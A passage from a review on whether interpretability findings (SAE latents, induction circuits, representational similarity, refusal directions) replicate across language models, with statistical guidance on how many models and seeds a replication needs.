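The average also combines very different kinds of latent. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. On inspection, most near-perfect matches responded to a single token, such as a digit or a punctuation mark. Latents for more complex properties usually had matches with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two latents responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Latents whose best match had a correlation below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

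Matches on single tokens reveal little about what the models learned, because both models receive the same tokens. The experiments on random transformers showed that an SAE can find latents for single words even in an untrained network. Matches among complex latents are better evidence of universality, although their scores are lower. Wang, Ge and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV, another non-transformer architecture, and got similar but slightly lower scores.

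Matching latents also tended to be at the same relative depth. The best match for a latent in layer 3 of Pythia was usually around layer 6 of Mamba.

### Induction without attention heads

The same study looked for Mamba's equivalent of the induction circuit. The researchers used random sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should continue with B. They replaced one internal value at a time with its value from a sequence that had a different token in place of B, and recorded how much the model's score for B fell.

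Replacing the running state in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, whereas replacing it in any other layer lowered the score by no more than about 2. In layer 17, the important information entered the state at the token after B, where the convolution combines A and B. The layer stores the pair in its state, and the model retrieves B from it when A appears again.

Described this way, Mamba and the transformer use the same algorithm. Both associate each token with the one before it and use that association when the earlier token reappears. But they store it at different positions. In "Harry Potter walked", a transformer stores the association at "Potter", while Mamba stores it one token later, at "walked". Replacing the input to Mamba's state at "Potter" changed the score by at most 0.01, so someone who tested only the position that matters in a transformer would have concluded that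 Mamba has no such mechanism.

Wang, Ge and colleagues saw the same one-position offset in an early look at IOI, where information about each name entered the state at the following token. They don't know why the offset occurs, and Mamba's architecture doesn't require it. They call their comparison of the two induction circuits qualitative because they had no measure of how similar the circuits are.

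### The geometry of features in different models

Two models can have latents that respond to the same tokens but arrange them differently in activation space. Lan and colleagues tested for this by pairing latents according to their activity and then comparing the geometry of the paired decoder vectors. The table gives their SVCCA scores after filtering, with the average score for shuffled pairs as a baseline:

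| Models | SVCCA | Shuffled pairs | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 0.84 | 0.008 | About 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B (layer 11) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 21) | 0.70 | 0.009 | Roughly 10–30% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B (layer 25) | 0.30 | – | 7% |

Middle layers were generally the most similar, and the first layer was never significantly more similar than chance. RSA, which compares the distances between latents, gave much lower scores than SVCCA (0.195 versus 0.70 for the two Gemma-2 models, for example). SVCCA ignores stretching and skewing, so the two spaces may agree well after a linear transformation but less well on which latents are close together.

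Latents about one topic were often arranged similarly in different models. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 pairs of latents about emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when shuffled. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, latents about countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 when shuffled, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). That test had only 21 pairs, so it could easily have missed a real similarity.

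Lan and colleagues also trained SAEs on a Pythia-70M with random weights and compared them with SAEs on the trained model. The scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filter. This suggests that the text and the tokenizer alone don't produce the similar geometry. However, these SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the SAEs in the main Pythia comparison. With so little SAE training, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed the filter on average even when both models were trained.

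It is unclear whether the 0.70 between two Gemma models is close to the most that such SAEs can achieve or well below it, because pairs of SAEs trained on the same model have had very different scores. Two briefly trained SAEs on Pythia-70M that differed only in their random seed had an average SVCCA of 0.376 between corresponding layers, while two SAEs on a tiny one-layer model of children's stories scored 0.94 after filtering. To find out, researchers would have to train the same kind of SAE twice on each Gemma model and compare the results.

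Both models in each pair also come from one developer. The method can't compare Gemma with Llama, because it requires a common tokenizer.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train a single dictionary for several models instead of matching separate ones. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) maps activations to one shared set of concepts, and each model's own decoder reconstructs that model's activations from those concepts. For each training batch, one randomly chosen model provides the input, and the decoders must reconstruct the activations of all the models.

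Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended the idea to language models with different tokenizers. They used four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Their method works as follows:

1. An alignment program divides each text into stretches that end at a token boundary in all four models, and takes each model's activation at the last token of the stretch.
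2. Each model's own encoder turns its activation into a score for every latent in the common dictionary.
3. In half of the training steps, the four sets of scores are rescaled to equal size and added, and the 128 latents with the highest totals become active for all the models. In the other half, one randomly chosen model selects the 128 latents for everyone.
4. Each model's decoder has to rebuild its own activation from its own scores, and also from the scores of each other model.

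When latents were selected from each model's activations alone, as in normal use, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs trained on each model. The shared latents were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as latents from separate SAEs matched after training. On average, 59 of the 128 latents selected for a piece of text were the same in all four models.

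This training certainly imposes some of the agreement between models rather than finding features they already have in common, because step 3 makes the models use the same latents and step 4 rewards them for using compatible strengths. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three criteria for a shared dictionary (choosing the same latents and activating them to similar degrees). The third is whether the latents have the same meaning in every model.

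There is evidence that the agreement SharedSAE finds between models is real. It persists when each model selects latents alone. An earlier method, SPARC, had higher correlations than SharedSAE when the models selected latents by joint vote but lower ones when each selected alone, so much of SPARC's apparent agreement came from the vote. Descriptions of SharedSAE's latents also carry over between models, although training never rewarded this. The clarity of a description in one model correlated at about 0.9 with its clarity in another. But only about a tenth of the description and model combinations passed the test for a clear description, roughly the same share as for ordinary SAEs.

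For the third, they froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder, a decoder and bias terms for a new model. They left each of the four original models out of the dictionary's training in turn and attached it afterwards. On average, the frozen dictionary explained 97.9% as much variance as the left-out model's own SAE. Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer that came out after the dictionary was trained, did as well with the frozen dictionary as with its own SAE.

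This last test rules out the possibility that the dictionary works only for the models it was trained on. But the new encoder still learns to reproduce latent activations determined by the original models. Its success shows, as a successful probe would, that the new model's activations contain the information needed to predict when each latent should be active. A model can contain that information without having a separate feature for it. Attaching a transformer with random weights would help show how much of the agreement any network could achieve.

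As with ordinary SAEs, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without being unique. Explained variance differed by at most 0.003 across three SharedSAE runs with different seeds, but the runs may still have learned different latents. The results are therefore stronger evidence that several models can share one dictionary than that this dictionary contains the features the models have in common.

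The models are also more similar in when a latent is active than in what it does. The same descriptions gave correlations of about 0.9 for clarity but only 0.37 for faithfulness, which concerns a latent's causal effect on the output. Other scores for how latents respond to inputs and influence outputs correlated at 0.52 and 0.48. In qualitative tests, steering with one latent moved all the models towards the same concept. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models' functional alignment is partial and that some computation is specific to each model.

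### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that, as models become more capable, they converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, even when their architectures, training data or modalities (such as text and images) differ. The main evidence was that similarity scores rose with capability, including between vision models and language models. If the hypothesis is true, more capable models should be easier to compare with one another.

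The trend depends on scores from models of different sizes being comparable, and for some measures they aren't. Take linear CKA, and suppose two models have completely unrelated random activations with d dimensions each, recorded on n inputs. The numerator ‖XᵀY‖² then averages nd², while ‖XᵀX‖² and ‖YᵀY‖² each average about nd(n + d). Dividing gives

CKA expected by chance ≈ d / (n + d).

With 1,000 inputs, chance similarity is 0.43 for models with 768 dimensions and 0.80 for models with 4,096. Two large models would therefore look much more alike than two small ones even if none of them had anything in common. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so chance similarity would be lower in practice, but it would still tend to rise with width.

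Depth inflates scores in another way, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. If the scores were independent, normally distributed noise, the best of 144 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,600 about 3.4.

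*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for both effects by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, repeating the choice of the best layers on that data. After this correction, the convergence in overall geometry reported in earlier work largely disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* reports that this holds for CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best rotation.

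Agreement between models about which inputs are neighbours remained after the correction, and it still rose with model size. To measure it, researchers find the k inputs closest to a given input in each model and calculate the fraction that appear on both lists. If two models each list ten neighbours for a photograph of a dog and three appear on both lists, the score for that photograph is 0.3. For unrelated models, the expected score is about k/n, where n is the number of inputs, or 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, regardless of the models' width.

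*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not necessarily on the whole geometry. This claim is weaker because two spaces can have the same neighbours but different geometries. The paper adds that similarity has no true scale, so its tests can find evidence for convergence but can't prove it.

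"Local" may also be the wrong word for what converges. The measures that survived compare only nearby inputs, but they also record only which inputs are closest, not the exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that the contrast between local and global measures mixes these two differences. Even among near neighbours, the distances didn't become more alike. Models may therefore agree on the relations between inputs but not on the distances, whatever the scale.

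### Similar representations, different reasoning?

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether models with similar representations also reason in similar ways. They gave 14 instruction-tuned models from eight families 800 problems on maths, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and checked some of the results on two larger models. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem and compared every pair of models with CKA.

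They first compared problems that most models got wrong with problems that most got right. Average CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models converge because they represent the world correctly, since they should then be most alike on the problems they solve. The hard group was slightly smaller (201 problems compared with 224), which raises CKA, but by at most 0.03 according to the chance formula above.

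The result varied between subjects, however. Models were clearly more alike on hard problems than on easy ones in science (by 0.110) and on misconceptions (by 0.084). For common sense the difference was only 0.007, and in maths it was reversed, with a similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They say that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs its own test.

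They then split each model's layers at the first layer from which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They concluded that models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

This may exaggerate the difference in reasoning. All the activations come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so they leave out any reasoning in the answer. The final layers also prepare a prediction in the model's vocabulary, which differs between families, so two models could follow the same steps and still diverge in these layers.

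The early layers' CKA of 0.875 may reflect little of what the models learned, because the baselines are also high. Pairs of models with random weights averaged 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models in the same comparison. The chance formula gives 0.79 for unrelated activations with 3,000 dimensions and 800 problems. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture instead of training. This agrees with the finding that CKA trends fade after correction, but it weakens their claim that trained models share an understanding of the input.

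Finally, they tested whether models use their shared information. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another would answer correctly 66% of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the test. But a direction can predict success without being part of the reasoning. It might only encode that a question is easy, in which case removing it shouldn't change the answer.

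The study clearly shows that a high CKA is not evidence of shared reasoning, but it provides weaker evidence that the models reason differently. To show that they do, researchers would have to find the mechanism each model uses on a problem and intervene on it, as in the work on IOI.

### What carries over best

Descriptions of an algorithm have carried over best, provided they don't name components. "Associate each token with the one before it, then look up the association" holds for transformers of many sizes and for Mamba, even though Mamba has no attention heads. Features for single tokens also recur almost everywhere, but partly because the models process the same text. Rough statements about depth have also carried over well, both for latents in Pythia and Mamba and for the middle layers in Lan and colleagues' comparisons.

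Some findings about how activations change as a model reasons also recur in other models. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied QwQ-32B on a block-stacking puzzle whose actions had misleading names. As the model reasoned, its representation of each action became less dependent on the name and closer to an average over many naming schemes. Four other models, based on Qwen, Llama and Seed, showed the same trend. The study computed this average from activations about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning, so any model's representations were likely to become somewhat more similar to it up to that point. However, representations of different actions also moved apart, which a general drift towards the average wouldn't explain.

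Claims about how much a mechanism matters have carried over less well. Large transformers have induction heads, but researchers still dispute how much of in-context learning those heads account for. Shared latents are active in the same contexts, but their effects are less similar. The role of a single head is even less reliable, as with the negative name movers. Exact locations and directions have carried over least well. A layer and head number from one family doesn't identify the corresponding head in another, and a steering vector from a model with 2,048 dimensions can't be added to the activations of one with 4,096 without a learned mapping between the two.

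## What does agreement across models prove, and how many models does it take?

When researchers find the same feature or circuit in several models, they know that the result of their test recurs. What else they can conclude depends on how good the evidence was within the first model:

| Evidence within the first model | Other models show the same | Other models don't |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The claim about the first model holds, and probably extends to models like those tested | The claim about the first model holds, but there is no support for a claim about models in general |
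| Weak | Something recurs, but it could be an effect of the method, or a different property from the one named | Neither claim has support |

Strong evidence means that interventions had the predicted effect, that the same interventions on controls such as random components did not, and that the result held with new prompts and new analysis seeds.

### When a finding doesn't replicate

A failed replication doesn't refute a sound claim about one model. For example, Nanda and colleagues' first network used frequency 14 to add numbers, even though none of their four new networks did.

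The failure can also come from the second test. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied the direction that makes a model refuse requests, using 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from the activations of one to those of the other. They used the map to carry the first model's refusal direction into the second, added it to the second model's activations, and counted how many harmless requests the model now refused. The table gives the effect as a percentage of what the second model's own refusal direction achieved:

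| Prompts used to fit the map | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless instructions | 102% |
| No map (a random direction) | 1% |

Researchers who had fitted the map on maths problems alone might have concluded that the models represent refusal in unrelated ways.

The 102% is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, so any map that fits both kinds of instruction well will send one model's refusal direction close to the other's, even if the models have little else in common. The 54% is more informative because that map was fitted on ordinary questions and still did far better than a random direction.

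Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, show how to treat a null result. They built a graph of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which edges link SAE latents in layer 14 to latents in layer 22 that are active on the same texts. They kept the 10,000 strongest edges and measured how many changed after fine-tuning. A light form of reinforcement learning made the model more accurate at its task, but changed the graph by no more than the difference between two such training runs. Chen and colleagues call this a non-detection. The graph may still have changed, because the comparison can miss a change that all the runs share.

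### Why replication doesn't confirm a label

A mistaken interpretation can replicate as well as a correct one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that strongly affected the answer. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 reduced the lead by 24%.

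When Yavuz gave these neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the model's answer hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so it couldn't be what made the model answer Paris rather than Stockholm. Zeroing them had removed a roughly constant signal that the model needed. The study was small, but repeating the zeroing test on more questions or more models would only have repeated the mistake of calling them "capital city neurons".

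In a similar case, Chen and colleagues found that a few latents in their reinforcement-learning models received a large share of the total edge weight. The weight was just as concentrated before the training, when the top 1% of active latents in layer 22 already received 42.7% of it. Researchers who looked only at the trained models would have seen this concentration in every run and could have mistaken it for an effect of the training.

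Agreement also doesn't show that models use what they share. Removing the information about correctness that Usama and Chang's probes carried between models changed few answers. Usama and Chang also found that two models' activations were more alike on problems where their answers differed (an average CKA of 0.951) than on problems where their answers matched (0.906).

### How many explanations fit one network?

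A replicated explanation may also be one of several that fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". In total, 56 formulas with up to three levels of logic gates compute it.

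Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions:

- **From circuit to algorithm.** They tested every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron that fitted its activity. There were 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total.
- **From algorithm to circuit.** They took two of the 56 formulas and looked for neurons that behaved like the formula's intermediate steps when they intervened on them. They found 159 perfect placements, and both formulas had some.

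When the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These counts are too low because the search skipped the denser circuits. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The counts may exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives researchers few chances to tell two explanations apart, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a neuron that does nothing important. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

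*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a reason to expect rival circuits in large models too. It proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task, because different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same output. Suppose 40 edges each add between 0 and 1 to the score of the right answer. They form about a trillion subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 40. If we divide that range into steps of 0.01, each step contains 275 million subsets on average. Totals within a step differ by at most 0.01, which doesn't change the prediction when the right answer leads by a comfortable margin. The proof doesn't show that the model relies on all the rival circuits equally.

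Yavuz found rival groups of neurons in real language models. He used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. He copied the activity of 12 neurons from a prompt that asked only for the first step into the model as it processed the two-step question. Across three model families, this made the models prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28, two groups of neurons with no neurons in common could each switch the answer. He judged these cases by the models' scores and didn't check the text they would write. The effect replicated across families, but in most cases no single group of neurons was necessary for it.

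### Why more models may not help

Replication helps to choose between two explanations only if they predict different results. If a test is r times as likely to succeed under explanation A as under explanation B, successes in k independent models multiply the odds of A over B by rᵏ. Five successes multiply the odds by 243 if r = 3, but no number of successes changes them if r = 1.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit passes the test if the output stays the same when researchers set everything outside the circuit to 0. The circuits with only A, only B, and both nodes all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, although the network uses both.

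A different intervention distinguishes the circuits. If researchers set A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit with only B outputs 0 when X is 0, so it doesn't match the network. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether researchers need a unique explanation. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Similarly, an explanation that predicts a model's behaviour, or lets people control it, may be good enough even if others exist. This standard is reasonable for prediction but harder to meet for control. Someone who believed the A-only explanation and removed A to stop the network from outputting 1 would see no change, because B would still produce that output.

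### Agreement without a shared mechanism

Several things can make models look alike:

| Source of agreement | How it works | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The method | It gives similar results for almost any network | Run it on models with random weights |
| The analysis text | Both models respond to the same words | Repeat the comparison on other text |
| The tokenizer | Both models receive the same units, so features for single tokens match | Compare models with different tokenizers |
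| The training text or recipe | Both models learn the same common patterns at the same time | Add models trained on other text or in another way |
| Distillation | One model learned to imitate the other's outputs | Treat the two as one model |
| A coarse description | It fits every model that can do the task | Say in advance what result would contradict it |

If two models learn the same circuit because they were trained on the same text, they really do share a mechanism, whereas a biased method can make different mechanisms look the same. But the finding may hold only for models trained on such text. Distillation can also lead models to share a circuit. Meta trained Llama-3.2-1B partly on the outputs of its larger Llama 3.1 models, so finding a circuit in both generations is less surprising than finding it in models from different developers.

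Ognev and colleagues tested their shared dictionary on text it had not been trained on, and concluded that the shared features came from the models, not the dictionary's training text. In a separate check of 90 latents, 88 had the same concept in all four models. This is good evidence against the second row of the table. It is weaker evidence against the fourth row, because the four language models probably learned from many of the same public web pages.

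### How many models are enough?

Suppose a training recipe produces a certain circuit in a fraction q of runs. The chance that k independent runs all have it is qᵏ. The 95% lower bound on q is the value at which this chance is exactly 5%:

q = 0.05^(1/k).

If q were any lower, k successes out of k would be less than 5% likely.

| Models tested, all with the circuit | 95% lower bound on its frequency |
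|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.72 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

In He and colleagues' study, all five of Stanford's seeds needed two heads to switch the answer at a threshold of 0.9. By this calculation, up to 45% of such runs could need a different number of heads. Trott found heads that attend to the previous token in all nine seeds of each model size, so up to 28% of runs at each size could lack them.

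If only eight of nine models have the circuit, the bound drops from 0.72 to 0.57. The model in which researchers first noticed the circuit shouldn't count, because they would have had nothing to replicate if it had been absent. Nanda and colleagues had five networks that used the same algorithm, but only the four later ones count as tests, so the bound is 0.47.

The calculation also assumes that the test never reports a circuit that isn't there. Suppose it does so in 30% of the models that lack the circuit. The share of positive results is then q + 0.3(1 − q), and solving for q lowers the bound for nine models from 0.72 to 0.60. For three models, the bound falls from 0.37 to 0.10, so a small replication with a poor test shows almost nothing about how common the circuit is.

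Models from one family are not independent, because they share an architecture, a training recipe and usually most of their training text. A standard correction divides the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With ρ = 0.8, nine models from three families count as about 3.5 independent ones. Researchers seldom know ρ, so counting families is safer than counting models when the claim is about language models in general.

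Comparing models in pairs produces fewer independent observations than pairs, because the same model appears in many of them. Armstrong and colleagues tested 110 pairs drawn from 11 models, with each model in 20 pairs. When they estimated uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs, the intervals were two to three times wider. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, the 110 pairs were equivalent to only about 12 to 28 independent ones. Even this estimate treats the three Llama models, the three Qwen models and the three Gemma models as independent of one another.

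Chen and colleagues prove a similar limit for comparisons between a base model and k fine-tuned versions of it. Even if the base model were no different from another run, it would have a chance of up to 1/(k + 1) of being the odd one out. Supervised fine-tuning changed 5.7% to 6.2% of the graph, by Jaccard distance, while two fine-tuned runs differed by only 3.4% to 3.8%. That gap is about 18 times the standard deviation of the distances between runs. But with four runs, the p-value can't go below 1/5, even though they form six pairs. Reaching 0.05 this way would take 19 runs.

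Comparing two training methods is cheaper. Chen and colleagues also trained four models with another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), for the same number of steps. These moved 3.2% to 3.6% away from the base model, so the two ranges didn't overlap. If the training method made no difference, the chance of such a clean separation would be at most

2 · 4! · 4! / 8! = 0.029.

Eight runs are therefore enough to show that the methods differ, though not to show how often either one produces a particular circuit.

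### Why thousands of prompts don't replace seeds

More prompts make a claim about one model more precise, but they don't show how much models differ. If researchers test k models on n prompts each, the squared standard error of the average success rate is

σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn),

where p is the average success rate and σ is the standard deviation between models. More prompts shrink only the second term.

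In He and colleagues' five seeds, the best pair of heads succeeded on 90.5% to 97.5% of prompts, which gives a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. With these figures, we can compare three designs for estimating the average over all seeds:

| Design | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 seed, 2,000 prompts | 2,000 | 3.3 points |
| 1 seed, 200,000 prompts | 200,000 | 3.3 points |
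| 5 seeds, 400 prompts each | 2,000 | 1.6 points |

A hundred times as many prompts on one seed make no visible difference, whereas spreading the original 2,000 over five seeds halves the error.

### Designing a replication

Suppose researchers want to know whether Pythia models with 160 million parameters usually use name movers for IOI. A study could go as follows:

1. **State the population.** Here it is every run that the Pythia-160M recipe could produce. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often describe models trained on at least 90% English text simply as "language models". They cite the "Bender rule", which asks researchers to name the languages they study.
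2. **Decide what counts as the same.** Before looking at new models, the researchers write down what a head must do to qualify as a name mover, which threshold they will use, and what would count as a failure.
3. **Measure the rerun noise.** They repeat the search on one model with new prompts, as described for circuits earlier, and use the spread as the yardstick for differences between models.
4. **Change one factor at a time.** They test the nine PolyPythias seeds first, then other sizes, then other families.
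5. **Add controls.** They run the same search on models with random weights and ablate random heads in the trained ones.
6. **Report every model.** The bound for nine successes out of nine is wrong if the researchers tested twelve models and left out three.

The second step matters because researchers could otherwise choose whichever threshold or matching rule shows agreement, as with the levels of description for arithmetic networks. Mahale warns that stability is "exactly the kind of claim that flexibility can manufacture". Researchers can also predict the resources a test will need. When He and colleagues did this for their language models, 89% of the tests stayed within the predicted range.

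Rerun noise can come from the hardware. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), running the same code on a different graphics processor (GPU) changed several scores by up to 0.21 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues withdrew a result for this reason. At 12, 29 and 60 training steps, 0, 2 and 4 of the four DPO models had differed from the base model by more than the rerun noise, so the effect seemed to grow with training. But they had built the base model's graph on a different type of GPU from most of the others. When they rebuilt all the graphs on one type, the counts were 3, 1 and 3.

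Random controls need repeating too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares ablating selected heads with ablating random heads from the same layers. With eight more random draws on a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, the results stayed within about one percentage point, so one draw would have been enough. On a Pythia model of similar size, the effect depended mostly on which heads were drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws when a random control has a large or unexpected effect.

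*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) follows part of this plan in studying how models tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word. It first analyses a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, then repeats the experiments on versions trained with other seeds and the full analysis on a 410-million-parameter model. Because it varies seed and size separately, it can attribute changes in where the important attention heads are to the seed.

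The main objection to these checks is the compute they require. Song and colleagues accept that researchers with one practical question about one model may do better to use their compute to train a single SAE for longer, but think these researchers should then list the missing consistency check as a limitation. People who compare SAE designs or publish SAEs for others to use have less reason to skip the check, because many later results may depend on one run.

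### Models that exist in only one training run

Nobody outside a few companies can retrain a frontier model, and even the companies are unlikely to do it just to test a circuit. But many other reruns remain possible:

- With the weights alone, researchers can change the prompts, the analysis seed, the settings and the discovery algorithm. They can also test a copy of the architecture with random weights.
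- If the developer kept checkpoints, they can test whether the finding depends on when training stopped.
- They can repeat the fine-tuning from the same base model with several seeds, as Chen and colleagues did. This costs far less than pre-training, but it only shows how much the fine-tuning varies.
- They can train small models with the same recipe and several seeds. Applying the results to the large model then requires an assumption that these experiments can't test.

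Together, these reruns can establish that this model has a certain circuit, which may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the model. The reruns can't establish how often the same training recipe would produce the circuit, whether the architecture or the data made it inevitable, or whether the next version will have it. Finding the circuit in one model gives a lower bound of 0.05, at 95% confidence, on how often the recipe produces it. If the hypothesis came from studying that same model, there is no bound.

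Trott responds to the complaint that most models lack alternative seeds. He says that the difficulty of studying generalisation doesn't make it less important, and that not every study needs every kind of comparison. For example, a study of where attention heads are located needs several seeds but no checkpoints.

### Would automated analysis make generalisation unnecessary?

If software could find the circuits in any new model within hours, researchers might be able to examine each model directly instead of guessing from older ones what it contains. On this view, the sample sizes above matter only until such software exists.

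Trott first replies that people would still want to know what makes two models alike, and that a theory of this would itself be a sign of progress. He adds that automated analysis would produce huge numbers of findings about individual models, and that researchers would need common terms, such as his axes of correspondence, to describe how those findings agree and differ.

Automated analysis also can't be run on a model that doesn't exist yet, so a developer choosing between two training recipes has to rely on what earlier models showed. Outsiders can't run it on a model whose weights are secret. Nor does it rule out rival explanations, since the one circuit a program returns for each model may be an arbitrary pick from many.

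Armstrong and colleagues suggest a middle way, carrying findings from one model to the next instead of rediscovering them. This saves little work for refusal, because anyone with the harmful and harmless prompts can find the new model's own direction. It is more useful when labelled data are scarce. Using 50 labelled questions on one model, they built a direction that scores answers by how likely they are to be correct. They then carried it to a second model with a map built from data that included unlabelled answers. The carried direction achieved 88% to 98% of the improvement from the second model's own direction, and did better than anything they could build from the second model without labels. They measured this by testing it on the second model with known answers, so anyone who skips that test is still generalising from earlier models.
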